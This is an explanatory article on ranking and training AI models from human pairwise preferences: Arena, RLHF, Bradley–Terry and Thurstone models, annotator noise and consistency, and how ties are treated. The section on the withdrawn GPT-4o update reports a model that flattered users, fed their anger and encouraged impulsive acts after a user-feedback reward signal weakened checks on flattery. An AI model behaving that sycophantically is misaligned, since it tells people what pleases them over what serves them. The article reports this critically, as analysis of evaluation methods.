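# Choosing AI models by human pairwise preference: annotators, utilities and binary labels

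## Choosing between AI models by asking people which answer they prefer

Human pairwise preference is a method of comparing AI models in which a person reads two answers to the same request and reports which one is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but there is no comparable test for a condolence letter, so a developer who wants to know whether a new model writes better letters has to ask a person. Researchers call the person who compares the answers an annotator, while public websites usually say user or voter.

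### One comparison from start to finish

The best-known example of this method is Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any question or instruction of their own, and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side without the models' names. A careful set-up also randomises which answer appears on which side, so that a habit of favouring the left-hand one helps neither model. The visitor votes for the better answer, or keeps chatting with both models until one seems better. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the official ranking only if the models were still anonymous at the time, which keeps a company's reputation from influencing the result.

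Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training models with human feedback, offers a good specimen. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, shows the poems that two leading models of February 2025 wrote when he asked for a few lines about an optimistic goldfish. One is in neat rhymed couplets. The other is looser and has a joke about the fish's three-second memory. Suppose an annotator likes the couplets better. The database gains one row, with the prompt, the two models and a single digit: 1 if the annotator preferred the first model, 0 if the second. That digit is the binary label. It holds nothing about why she chose as she did, or whether she hesitated. (Arena also has buttons for a tie and for two bad answers.)

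### Why people compare instead of scoring

Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare answers because they saw no way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. A mark out of ten would seem more informative, but one person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine.

Work on simulated robots and Atari games provides an older, fairly good practical argument for asking people to compare rather than score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. Contractors answered in three to five seconds on average. With 900 such answers, less than an hour's work, the researchers taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a skill for which it is hard to write a scoring formula. They report, from experience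 rather than a controlled test, that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their one experiment comparing the two methods replaced the human with a program that knew the true score. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

A comparison gives only ordinal information, meaning which of two things is better, while a score also tries to capture cardinal information, meaning by how much. An annotator who finds the first answer slightly clearer and an annotator who finds the second answer useless both choose the first, so their labels are identical. Economists express the missing quantity as utility, a real number for how good an answer or a model is for one person. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the training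 of AI models with the theory of elections, where the same information is missing. Each voter's ballot follows from utilities that nobody observes and that the voter may not know either. For the same reason, a developer cannot simply ask annotators for their utilities.

Developers can also ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Lambert describes a five-step scale that allows a tie and an eight-step scale, used for Anthropic's early Claude models, that runs from "A is far better" to "B is far better" with no neutral middle. But he reports that almost everyone who trains on such data first reduces it to pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, which discards the strength of the preference.

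Psychologists ran into this problem a century ago, and in 1927 Louis Thurstone of the University of Chicago found a way partly around it. He was trying to measure things like the excellence of handwriting, which has no physical unit. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens on different days does not always give the same verdict. If specimen A wins 55 times in 100, the two are probably close in quality, and if it wins 99 times they are far apart. With some assumptions about how perception fluctuates, many better-or-worse verdicts can be turned into a scale that shows how far apart the specimens are. Thurstone was more cautious about pooling the verdicts of many people, which he thought safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of a specimen.

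The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out a related method for rating chess players in 1929, though *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) dates it to 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one score and calculates the chance of each result from the difference between two scores. The Elo ratings used in chess are closely related. Christiano and colleagues used the model to train neural networks in 2017, OpenAI applied the approach to a general-purpose language model in 2022, and Arena opened in 2023.

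### What the labels are for

The most visible use of pairwise preferences is the leaderboard. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its votes and publishes the resulting ranking, which developers quote when they launch a product.

Training is a less visible use of people's comparisons, and probably a more consequential one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these comparisons to build an automatic scorer, then trains a language model to produce answers that score highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the standard description in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps.

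1. The contractors wrote model answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this is a quick way to gather comparisons. From the pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for the kind of answer that the contractors tended to prefer.
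3. The language model wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all. The reward model marked each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

In the third step, the reward model uses what it has learned from a few dozen people's judgments of a limited number of answers to score every answer the system tries out in training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the particular tastes of those who had supplied it. Ouyang and colleagues caution that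 the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large.

Models are no longer trained on preferences alone. For its Command A model, the Canadian company Cohere used automatic checks where it could for mathematics and code, and preference pairs for areas such as safety and multilingual answers. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a final polishing phase that the team repeated until human preference stopped rising. People's comparisons thus determined when the model was finished, which is close to their third use, deciding which version to release to the public.

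Companies also place unreleased models on Arena under codenames, often several variants of the same model, and Arena tells visitors that their votes can directly influence "which models move forward". Arena sells evaluations to these companies, so it has an incentive to rate its own influence highly. A developer's own account of a release decision is better evidence, and OpenAI published an unusually frank one in May 2025.

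### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found it sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday the 27th, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

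OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, explains how the update came to be released. During training, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Before launch, it ran A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the new version, and it looked at their thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's automated behaviour tests also generally looked good, though none of the tests that governed deployment tracked sycophancy. Some of the in-house experts who try out each model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

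The case is an imperfect test of pairwise comparison, because a thumbs-up rates a single answer and OpenAI gives no figures for the A/B tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much the side-by-side votes counted. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI blames a combination of changes, including the thumbs signal, and suspects that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The account does show that a leading developer relied on user preference to release a model despite its own testers' doubts. As far as anyone can tell, the test results correctly measured what users preferred. The testers' doubts were about the model's behaviour, and a user who enjoys agreement will not report it as a fault. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

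### Eighty per cent of the votes

Better annotators, who notice flattery and mark it down, might fix that kind of failure. A second problem would remain even if every annotator knew exactly what was good for them and reported it without error. The following constructed example isolates this second problem.

Take two models, A and B, and an annotator population, meaning the distribution of people from which each comparison draws its annotator. Four fifths of these people find both models decent and A slightly better. The remaining fifth get almost nothing out of A and a great deal out of B, perhaps because B handles their language properly and A does not. On a scale from 0 to 1 the utilities are these:

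| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Reported preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 20% of people | 0.1 | 0.9 | B |
| Average utility | 0.50 | 0.58 | |

Model A has a win probability of 80%, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to B. This is a large lead on a leaderboard, and a company that used the labels to pick a release would pick A. Yet the average utility of A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, and that of B is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. If A replaces B, each member of the majority gains 0.1 and each member of the minority loses 0.8, so the minority's total loss outweighs the majority's total gain, even though the minority is only one fifth of annotators.

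In a second hypothetical population, the 80% majority values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, while the minority values A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. Here A is far better on average, at 0.82 to B's 0.20. The labels are still 80% for A, as in the first population, so collecting more of them would not distinguish the two. The populations differ in how strongly people prefer one answer to the other, but the labels record only which answer each annotator prefers.

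This is the case Thurstone set aside, a group "split in some curious way", and it may not be rare among chatbot users. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that people differ in whether they want brevity or thoroughness, caution or creativity. They object that a single score per model treats all votes as if one average person had cast them.

The example makes two assumptions that a critic could reject. The first is that different people's utilities can be put on one common scale, so that one person's 0.8 counts as eight times another person's 0.1, although no instrument can measure utilities this way. The second is that the developer should maximise average utility. Someone who believes that the majority should decide will not object to choosing A. But a developer who says that a model is better for its users, and offers a win rate as proof, is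 usually claiming that the model benefits them more, not only that more people prefer it. The question is when the labels support that claim, and what else a developer would have to ask people when they do not.

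## How a person's utilities become a binary label

Chance affects a binary label twice. The platform draws an annotator at random from the population, and that person might choose differently on another day. A win probability of 80% can therefore arise in different ways. Four in five annotators might always prefer model A while the fifth always prefers B, or every annotator might mildly prefer A and pick it four times out of five. If each annotator answers only once, both populations produce the same distribution of labels, and we can't tell them apart however much data we collect.

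### The draw of the annotator

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, treat the label as a single toss of a weighted coin. The weight of the coin is the win probability. To calculate it, suppose for now that people choose without noise, so that each annotator reliably picks whichever model gives them more utility. Write c = 1 for a person who gets more utility from A than from B, and c = 0 for a person who gets less. Then

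win probability of A = average of c over the annotator population.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this formula, with c = 1/2 for anyone whose two utilities are equal. In the 80/20 example from the previous section, the formula gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. With noise, each person chooses A with some probability p, and the win probability is the average of p over the population.

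Siththaranjan and colleagues group both kinds of chance under the term hidden context, which means anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the data the model learns from. The annotator's identity is one example, and the day of the week may be another. The instructions may also be hidden context, since one public dataset from Anthropic mixes judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. The formula works whatever the hidden context is, so a developer who wants to know how much of a split vote is disagreement and how much is noise needs further assumptions.

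### Noiseless labels carry no intensity

If people choose without noise, their labels contain no information about how strongly they prefer one option to the other. Applying a strictly increasing function f to all of a person's utilities changes none of their choices, because f(u(A)) is greater than f(u(B)) exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). The function can be different for each person.

Increasing the majority's utility gap from 0.1 to 0.8 and reducing the minority's from 0.8 to 0.1 turns the first hypothetical population in the previous section into the second without changing any label. As Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), a voting rule based on such labels cannot even distinguish a strong preference from an arbitrary choice between two equally good options.

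### Two models of noise

Economists and psychologists usually describe the noise within a person with a random utility model. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the standard form. Each option has a fixed quality plus a random term, and the person picks whichever option has the highest total at that moment. An annotator who compares A and B therefore chooses A if

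u(A) + noise on A > u(B) + noise on B,

with fresh noise each time. It remains to choose a distribution for the noise, and two choices have become standard.

Thurstone's model uses the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose that the two noise terms are independent and each has standard deviation s. Their difference is again normal, with standard deviation s√2, so

P(A wins) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (s√2)),

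where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z. The formula also works in reverse. A specimen of handwriting that wins 55 times in 100 is ahead by 0.13 of these standard deviations. One that wins 99 times is ahead by 2.33, or about 18.5 times as far.

The Bradley–Terry formula comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that hydrologists use for the highest flood of the year. The chance that a standard Gumbel draw falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Let d be the utility gap u(A) − u(B), and suppose that the noise on A comes out at t. Then A wins if the noise on B is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). To get the overall chance, average this over every possible t, using the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) as the weight:

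P(A wins) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−d))) dt.

The substitution v = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−v(1 + e^(−d))) from v = 0 to infinity, which is simply

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 when the gap is zero.

The logistic curve and the bell-curve version look almost alike in the middle, so analysts choose between them largely for convenience. But they give different estimates of how far ahead a winner is. Under Bradley–Terry, the specimen that wins 99 times in 100 leads by 23 times as much as the one that wins 55 times in 100, compared with 18.5 times as much under the bell curve. Even with perfect data, the estimated size of a preference depends partly on the noise distribution the analyst assumed.

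Both models also assume that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Makhijani and Ugander show that this rules out cycles, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Their counterexample for unequal noise is a set of four dice called Efron's dice. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has a 3 on every face, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. A language model that is very good on some prompts and very bad on others is more like die C than die B, so identically distributed noise is probably not a safe assumption for real models.

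### What β does

Some people choose more consistently than others, so the Bradley–Terry formula usually includes the inverse temperature β:

P(A wins) = σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))).

Gölz and colleagues give each person in the population their own utilities in this formula, on a scale from 0 to 1. At β = 0, each choice is a coin flip, however large the gap in utility. As β grows, the person picks the better option more often, and in the noiseless limit they always do. At β = 1, an annotator with utility 0 for one model and 1 for the other still picks the worse one 27% of the time. At β = 10, that annotator makes this mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons, but an annotator with a gap of only 0.1 still picks the worse model 27% of the time.

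β has no meaning until the scale of utilities is fixed, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. There is also no strong reason to think that everyone has the same β. A hasty annotator with a lot at stake (a utility gap of 0.8 and a β of 1) and a careful annotator with little at stake (a gap of 0.1 and a β of 8) both pick their favourite 69% of the time, which makes them look the same in the data.

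### How noise lets some intensity through

Noise in a person's choices carries information about the strength of her preference. Someone with a strong preference picks the same model almost every time, while someone who barely cares often picks the other one. If one person repeated the same comparison many times, we could calculate her utility gap from her choices. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the formula: the gap is the logarithm of her odds of choosing A, divided by β. One label per person is not enough to calculate each gap, but the average label across people keeps some of the information. The table applies the formula to the two populations that noiseless labels could not distinguish.

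| β | Win probability of A where B is better on average (the 80/20 example) | Win probability of A where A is far better on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| No noise | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the 80/20 example, the majority prefers A by a utility gap of 0.1 and the minority prefers B by a gap of 0.8. At β = 1, the win probability of A is therefore 0.8 × σ(0.1) + 0.2 × σ(−0.8) = 0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.310 = 0.48. B wins narrowly, although four in five people prefer A. A wins only when β is above about 4.9.

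The winner changes because the logistic curve is almost straight near the middle and flattens further out. Near the middle, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, so averaging people's probabilities amounts to averaging their utility gaps. At β = 1, the average gap of −0.08 gives a probability of about 1/2 − 0.02 = 0.48 of choosing A. Further out, the curve flattens because a probability can't exceed 100%. At β = 5 the minority already chooses B in 98% of comparisons, and a stronger preference could barely raise that figure. The majority's probability of choosing A keeps rising, from 52% at β = 1 to 62% at β = 5 and 73% at β = 10.

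Gölz and colleagues recall a simpler voting model without this problem. Each person votes for an option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so the expected number of votes equals the total utility, and enough votes will find the best option. Pairwise comparisons would also find it if the logistic curve were a straight line. But the curve bends, so, as Aiyer and Shao note, single votes reveal the average of σ(β × gap), while a developer who cares about average utility needs the average gap, and the two can favour different models.

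Relying on noise also requires many comparisons. At β = 1, a developer would need roughly 3,000 before the usual 95% margin of error excluded an even split between A and B. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, found a similar limit in a simulation. When they scaled down the true scores, which brings comparisons closer to coin flips, even a better choice of pairs to compare could not make the learned ranking accurate.

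### Why a mixed population may not fit one model

With only two models, a single Bradley–Terry score difference can reproduce any win probability. With three, one score per model may not reproduce all the win probabilities, even if every individual follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Suppose half the population has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for models X, Y and Z (a wider scale than before), the other half is indifferent between all three, and β = 1. People with preferences choose X over Y with probability σ(2) = 88%, and indifferent people split evenly, so X beats Y with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 69%. Y beats Z with the same probability. X beats Z with probability 0.5 × σ(4) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74%, but Bradley–Terry scores that fit the first two results would predict 83%.

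No single Bradley–Terry model fits these three numbers. Score differences add in such a model, so odds multiply. Each 69% win probability is odds of about 2.23 to 1, so X should beat Z with odds of 2.23 × 2.23, or about 4.97 to 1, a probability of 83%. A developer who had compared only neighbouring models would overestimate X's probability of beating Z by nine percentage points.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) writes this rule as a formula for the third pair and shows that the result can be very sensitive to small changes in the other two. If two good models each beat a weak one 99% of the time, the formula predicts that they are evenly matched. If one of them instead beats the weak model 99.9% of the time, the formula predicts that it beats the other good model 91% of the time. Very few datasets could reliably distinguish 99% from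 99.9%.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when developers fit a Bradley–Terry model anyway, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities. They define closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and give more weight to pairs that people compare more often. If annotators compare each pair of X, Y and Z equally often, the fit gives 65% for each neighbouring pair and 78% for the outer pair, so all three numbers are wrong. More data does not correct these errors. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found an average error of 2.8 percentage points when the data followed a Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they did not. Gölz and colleagues call the person described by such a fit a "mythical" user.

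Pukdee and colleagues also work out when a Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly. Each answer must have a positive number h such that, for every pair of answers, the ratio of one answer's wins to its losses against the other equals the ratio of their h values. Data meet this condition if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two separate distributions. An answer's score is then the logarithm of its probability of being drawn as a winner divided by its probability of being drawn as a loser. Conversely, any set of win probabilities that fits a Bradley–Terry model could have come from data of this kind.

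The condition applies to comparison data of any origin, including votes from a mixed population, but it does not specify which mixtures satisfy it. Developers can satisfy it by design if they generate good and bad answers from separate sources, but may well violate it if they edit the bad answer to make the good one.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. A single set of scores can fit the preferences only if the logarithms of the odds sum to zero around every loop of models, such as X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X. In the example the sum is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55, so no single set of scores fits.

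Preferences can pass the test even when people disagree. If half the population has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for three options and the other half has 0, 2 and 4, people split evenly on every pair. A Bradley–Terry model with three equal scores then fits perfectly, although nobody values the options equally. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* adds that choices driven by a shared habit, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers, can fit equally well, and the habit then affects the scores as though it were quality.

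An alternative is to fit the mixture itself. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) covers the case of two types of user, each with their own Bradley–Terry scores. With n models there are 2n − 1 unknowns and only n(n − 1)/2 pairs to estimate them from, so with fewer than five models the win probabilities are not enough to determine what each type prefers. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, allow any number of types, which is more realistic but adds more unknowns.

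### Do annotators have stable utilities?

All of this assumes that annotators have utilities. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often may not. Their position paper starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave largely unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Psychologists use a related term, constructed preference, for a judgment someone forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

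Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rate in two datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%. One PRISM annotator saw the same routine reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20% unless a few very consistent people supplied many of the pairs.

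The researchers then sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They attributed 57% of these cases to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preferences, a person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers told the two categories apart largely by the content of the exchange, so inconsistent scores for a greeting counted as a non-attitude almost by definition.

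Ghafouri and colleagues' result about harm matters more in practice. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were pure noise, it would not be linked to lower harm ratings. Some of the pattern may be an artefact, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

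It is less clear how far this applies to pairwise labels. Someone in a generous mood may score two answers 30 points higher than usual and still prefer the same one. Christiano and colleagues found it easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But they also cite experiments in which people chose one option in a direct comparison and gave the other a higher rating, so comparisons differ from scores in more than noise.

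Defenders of random utility models reasonably reply that if a person picks A in 75% of situations, she has a weak preference for A, and it hardly matters whether she remembered it or constructed it each time. Ghafouri and colleagues largely agree when the person constructs the preference from relevant considerations. They object that the same model also assigns utilities to people who have no preference, and to people whose answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation. They argue that adding more parameters for each annotator would not solve this, because the remedies differ. A developer should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but rewrite a question that people misread.

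These answers do more damage if they favour one model. In the example with X, Y and Z, the labels would be the same if the indifferent half were people with no opinion. Their coin flips pull every win probability towards 50% and spoil the Bradley–Terry fit, but they do not change which model wins each pair. A habit of picking the left-hand answer is also fairly harmless if the platform randomises the sides. A habit of picking the longer answer is worse, because it helps the wordier model every time. Differences in how people understand the question are also worse. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both may be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference.

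### When one person's priorities conflict

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, start from a person who does have stable values, but has several of them. Say that an annotator compares a frank answer with a gentle one, and cares about both honesty and kindness. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence on each side separately. Let s⁺ be the total weight of her reasons for the frank answer and s⁻ the total weight of her reasons for the gentle one. Two quantities follow:

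total strength of her reasons: r = s⁺ + s⁻

decisiveness: κ = s⁺ − s⁻

If r is below some threshold, she is indifferent. The paper's example is whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If r is large but κ is small by comparison, she is conflicted, as most people would be if they had to save either their mother or a thousand strangers.

A Bradley–Terry model uses only κ. Whether s⁺ and s⁻ are both 0.01 or both 0.5, κ is zero and the model predicts an even split. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are special cases of their own model, in which the distinction between conflict and indifference has no effect on what people do.

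The special case also requires that people can apply each of their priorities to a single comparison, which is not always possible. Someone may want a chatbot to be even-handed between political parties over thousands of answers, and no single pair of answers shows whether it is. Flanigan and Si show that labels from separate comparisons can contain no information about such a priority, even if the analyst knows that it might exist.

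One argument for forcing a choice is that a chatbot has to give some answer, so its developer needs to know which answer a torn person would choose. An older tradition in decision theory similarly treats a person's objectives as trade-offs within one overall utility. Flanigan and Si also want to keep pairwise comparisons, but they worry about how annotators resolve conflicts between their priorities. If torn annotators choose at random, their labels are noisy but not misleading. If they use a rule, such as following one priority and ignoring the rest, a learning algorithm will fit the rule as if it were their values.

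In Flanigan and Si's simulations, this behaviour caused large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Because the annotators were simulated, with priorities that combined linearly, the results do not show how often real people are torn between two chatbot answers. But the error would be hard to spot in practice, because an annotator who settles every difficult case in favour of the shorter answer produces the same labels as one who firmly prefers shorter answers.

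## Ties and how they are broken

In a random utility model with continuous noise, such as normal or Gumbel noise, the probability that an annotator finds two answers tied is zero. A tie would require u(A) plus its noise to equal u(B) plus its noise exactly. The Bradley–Terry formula also excludes ties, because its two win probabilities always add up to 1.

Real voters often declare ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,374,996 Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties made up 30 to 40% of votes in three smaller public datasets from the same site. Tang and colleagues describe only one kind of draw, so they may have counted Arena's "both bad" votes as ties, which would explain part of the difference.

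### What a tie can mean

Someone who asks for the capital of France and gets "Paris" twice is indifferent because both answers have the same utility for her. In other cases, one answer is slightly better, but the annotator does not notice. Writing about ties in 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper thought that a judge's "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect every small difference, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. A difference the annotator misses may still matter to a person who uses the model every day.

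An annotator can also be torn between two responses, like the conflicted person in Flanigan and Si's model. She has a lot at stake, but her vote looks the same as that of the annotator who read "Paris" in both responses.

Arena's "both bad" button is the only one that gives any information about the absolute quality of the answers. It doesn't measure how far apart they are, so a voter with utilities of 0.05 and 0.15 might press it and still prefer the second answer. Yet Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, discard these votes before fitting a ranking to Arena data. If neither of two models could write decent Yoruba, Yoruba speakers would presumably press "both bad", and their votes would not affect the ranking.

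### What to do with a tie

A developer can avoid ties by not offering a tie button. An annotator without a preference then has to pick an answer at random or by a habit, such as choosing the longer one. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) mentions a variant in which the judge sees the same pair repeatedly until she decides. This might suit first impressions of images shown for a few seconds, but a truly indifferent judge would never finish. A judge who picks A with probability a and B with probability b at each showing ends up choosing A with probability a/(a + b).

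A developer who does offer a tie button can settle each tie with a fair coin, or give each model half a win, as Chiang and colleagues did in their Arena rankings. The two methods agree in expectation. If a model wins a share w of its comparisons and ties a share t, the coin turns half of the ties into wins on average, so the expected score is

m = w + t/2,

which is exactly the score under half credit. But the coin adds noise. The variance of a single result is m(1 − m) with the coin and m(1 − m) − t/4 with half credit. For a model with 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties, this gives a standard error of about 0.05 with the coin and 0.03 with half credit, so the coin needs 2.7 times as many comparisons for the same precision. It can also create preferences that nobody has. If a person is indifferent between three models and a separate coin settles each of her three ties, she will appear to have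 cyclic preferences one time in four.

The slides for *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010) call half credit "crude", and Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, call it a heuristic. It also works less well when nearly all comparisons are ties. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, used half credit to rank text classifiers by automatic scores, with no human voters. The Bradley–Terry ranking changed from sample to sample when 88% of comparisons were ties, but stayed stable on another dataset with about two thirds ties. They conclude that a stable ranking takes more comparisons when ties are frequent.

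Many researchers drop ties, which can change how the models rank. Suppose two models have each been compared with the same opponent 100 times. One has the record above, and the other has 62 wins, 38 losses and no ties.

| Treatment of ties | 30 wins, 10 losses, 60 ties | 62 wins, 38 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | between 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Fair coin (on average) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Half a win each | 0.60 | 0.62 |
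| Ties dropped | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Fixed order, ties to this model | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Fixed order, ties to the opponent | 0.30 | 0.62 |

If each tie counts as half a win, a model's score depends on the difference between its wins and losses as a share of all comparisons, whereas dropping ties makes the score depend only on the ratio of wins to losses. Dropping ties cannot change the winner between two models, because the model with more wins than losses scores above one half either way. It can change the ranking when three or more models are compared, as on a leaderboard.

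Half credit seems fairer if the 60 ties come from people who really are indifferent. Replacing the common opponent with the often-tied model would please 20 more people in every 100 than it would disappoint, while replacing it with the rival model would please 24 more than it would disappoint. Dropping ties makes more sense if most of them are careless clicks.

A fixed order gives every tie to the same model, for example the one whose name comes first alphabetically. This is reproducible, and an indifferent person's labels never form a cycle, but it favours one model for no good reason. The rule is easier to defend when the favoured model is already in use and the developer wants any replacement to win outright.

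Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, compared three of these rules on Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, measuring each pair's margin, or the distance of its win rate from 50%. At the tenth percentile, where models are closely matched, the margin was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped, 10.5 with ties given half credit, and 9.3 with ties counted against the first model in a fixed order. Lee estimated that reliably detecting these margins takes 186, 300 and 385 judgments respectively.

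These numbers probably make half credit look worse than it is. They appear to come from a formula for binary labels, which ignores the lower variance of half credit. The 186 judgments also exclude the ties a developer would collect while gathering them. In the 30–10–60 record, the surplus of wins is 3.2 standard errors whether the developer drops the ties or gives half credit, but only 2 if a coin flip decides each tie.

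### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Instead of converting ties into wins and losses, a statistician can give them a probability of their own. Write π for the exponential of a model's Bradley–Terry score, so that A normally beats B with probability π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 adds one number, ν, which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = π(A) / (π(A) + ν π(B))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) π(A) π(B) / [(π(A) + ν π(B)) (ν π(A) + π(B))]

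The formula for a win by B is the first one with A and B swapped. Under this model, an annotator notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold η, where ν = e^η. A or B wins if its lead, including the noise, is greater than η, and otherwise they tie. Ties have positive probability even though the noise is continuous, because they cover an interval rather than a single point. At ν = 1 the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, and at ν = 3 two equally good AI models tie half the time.

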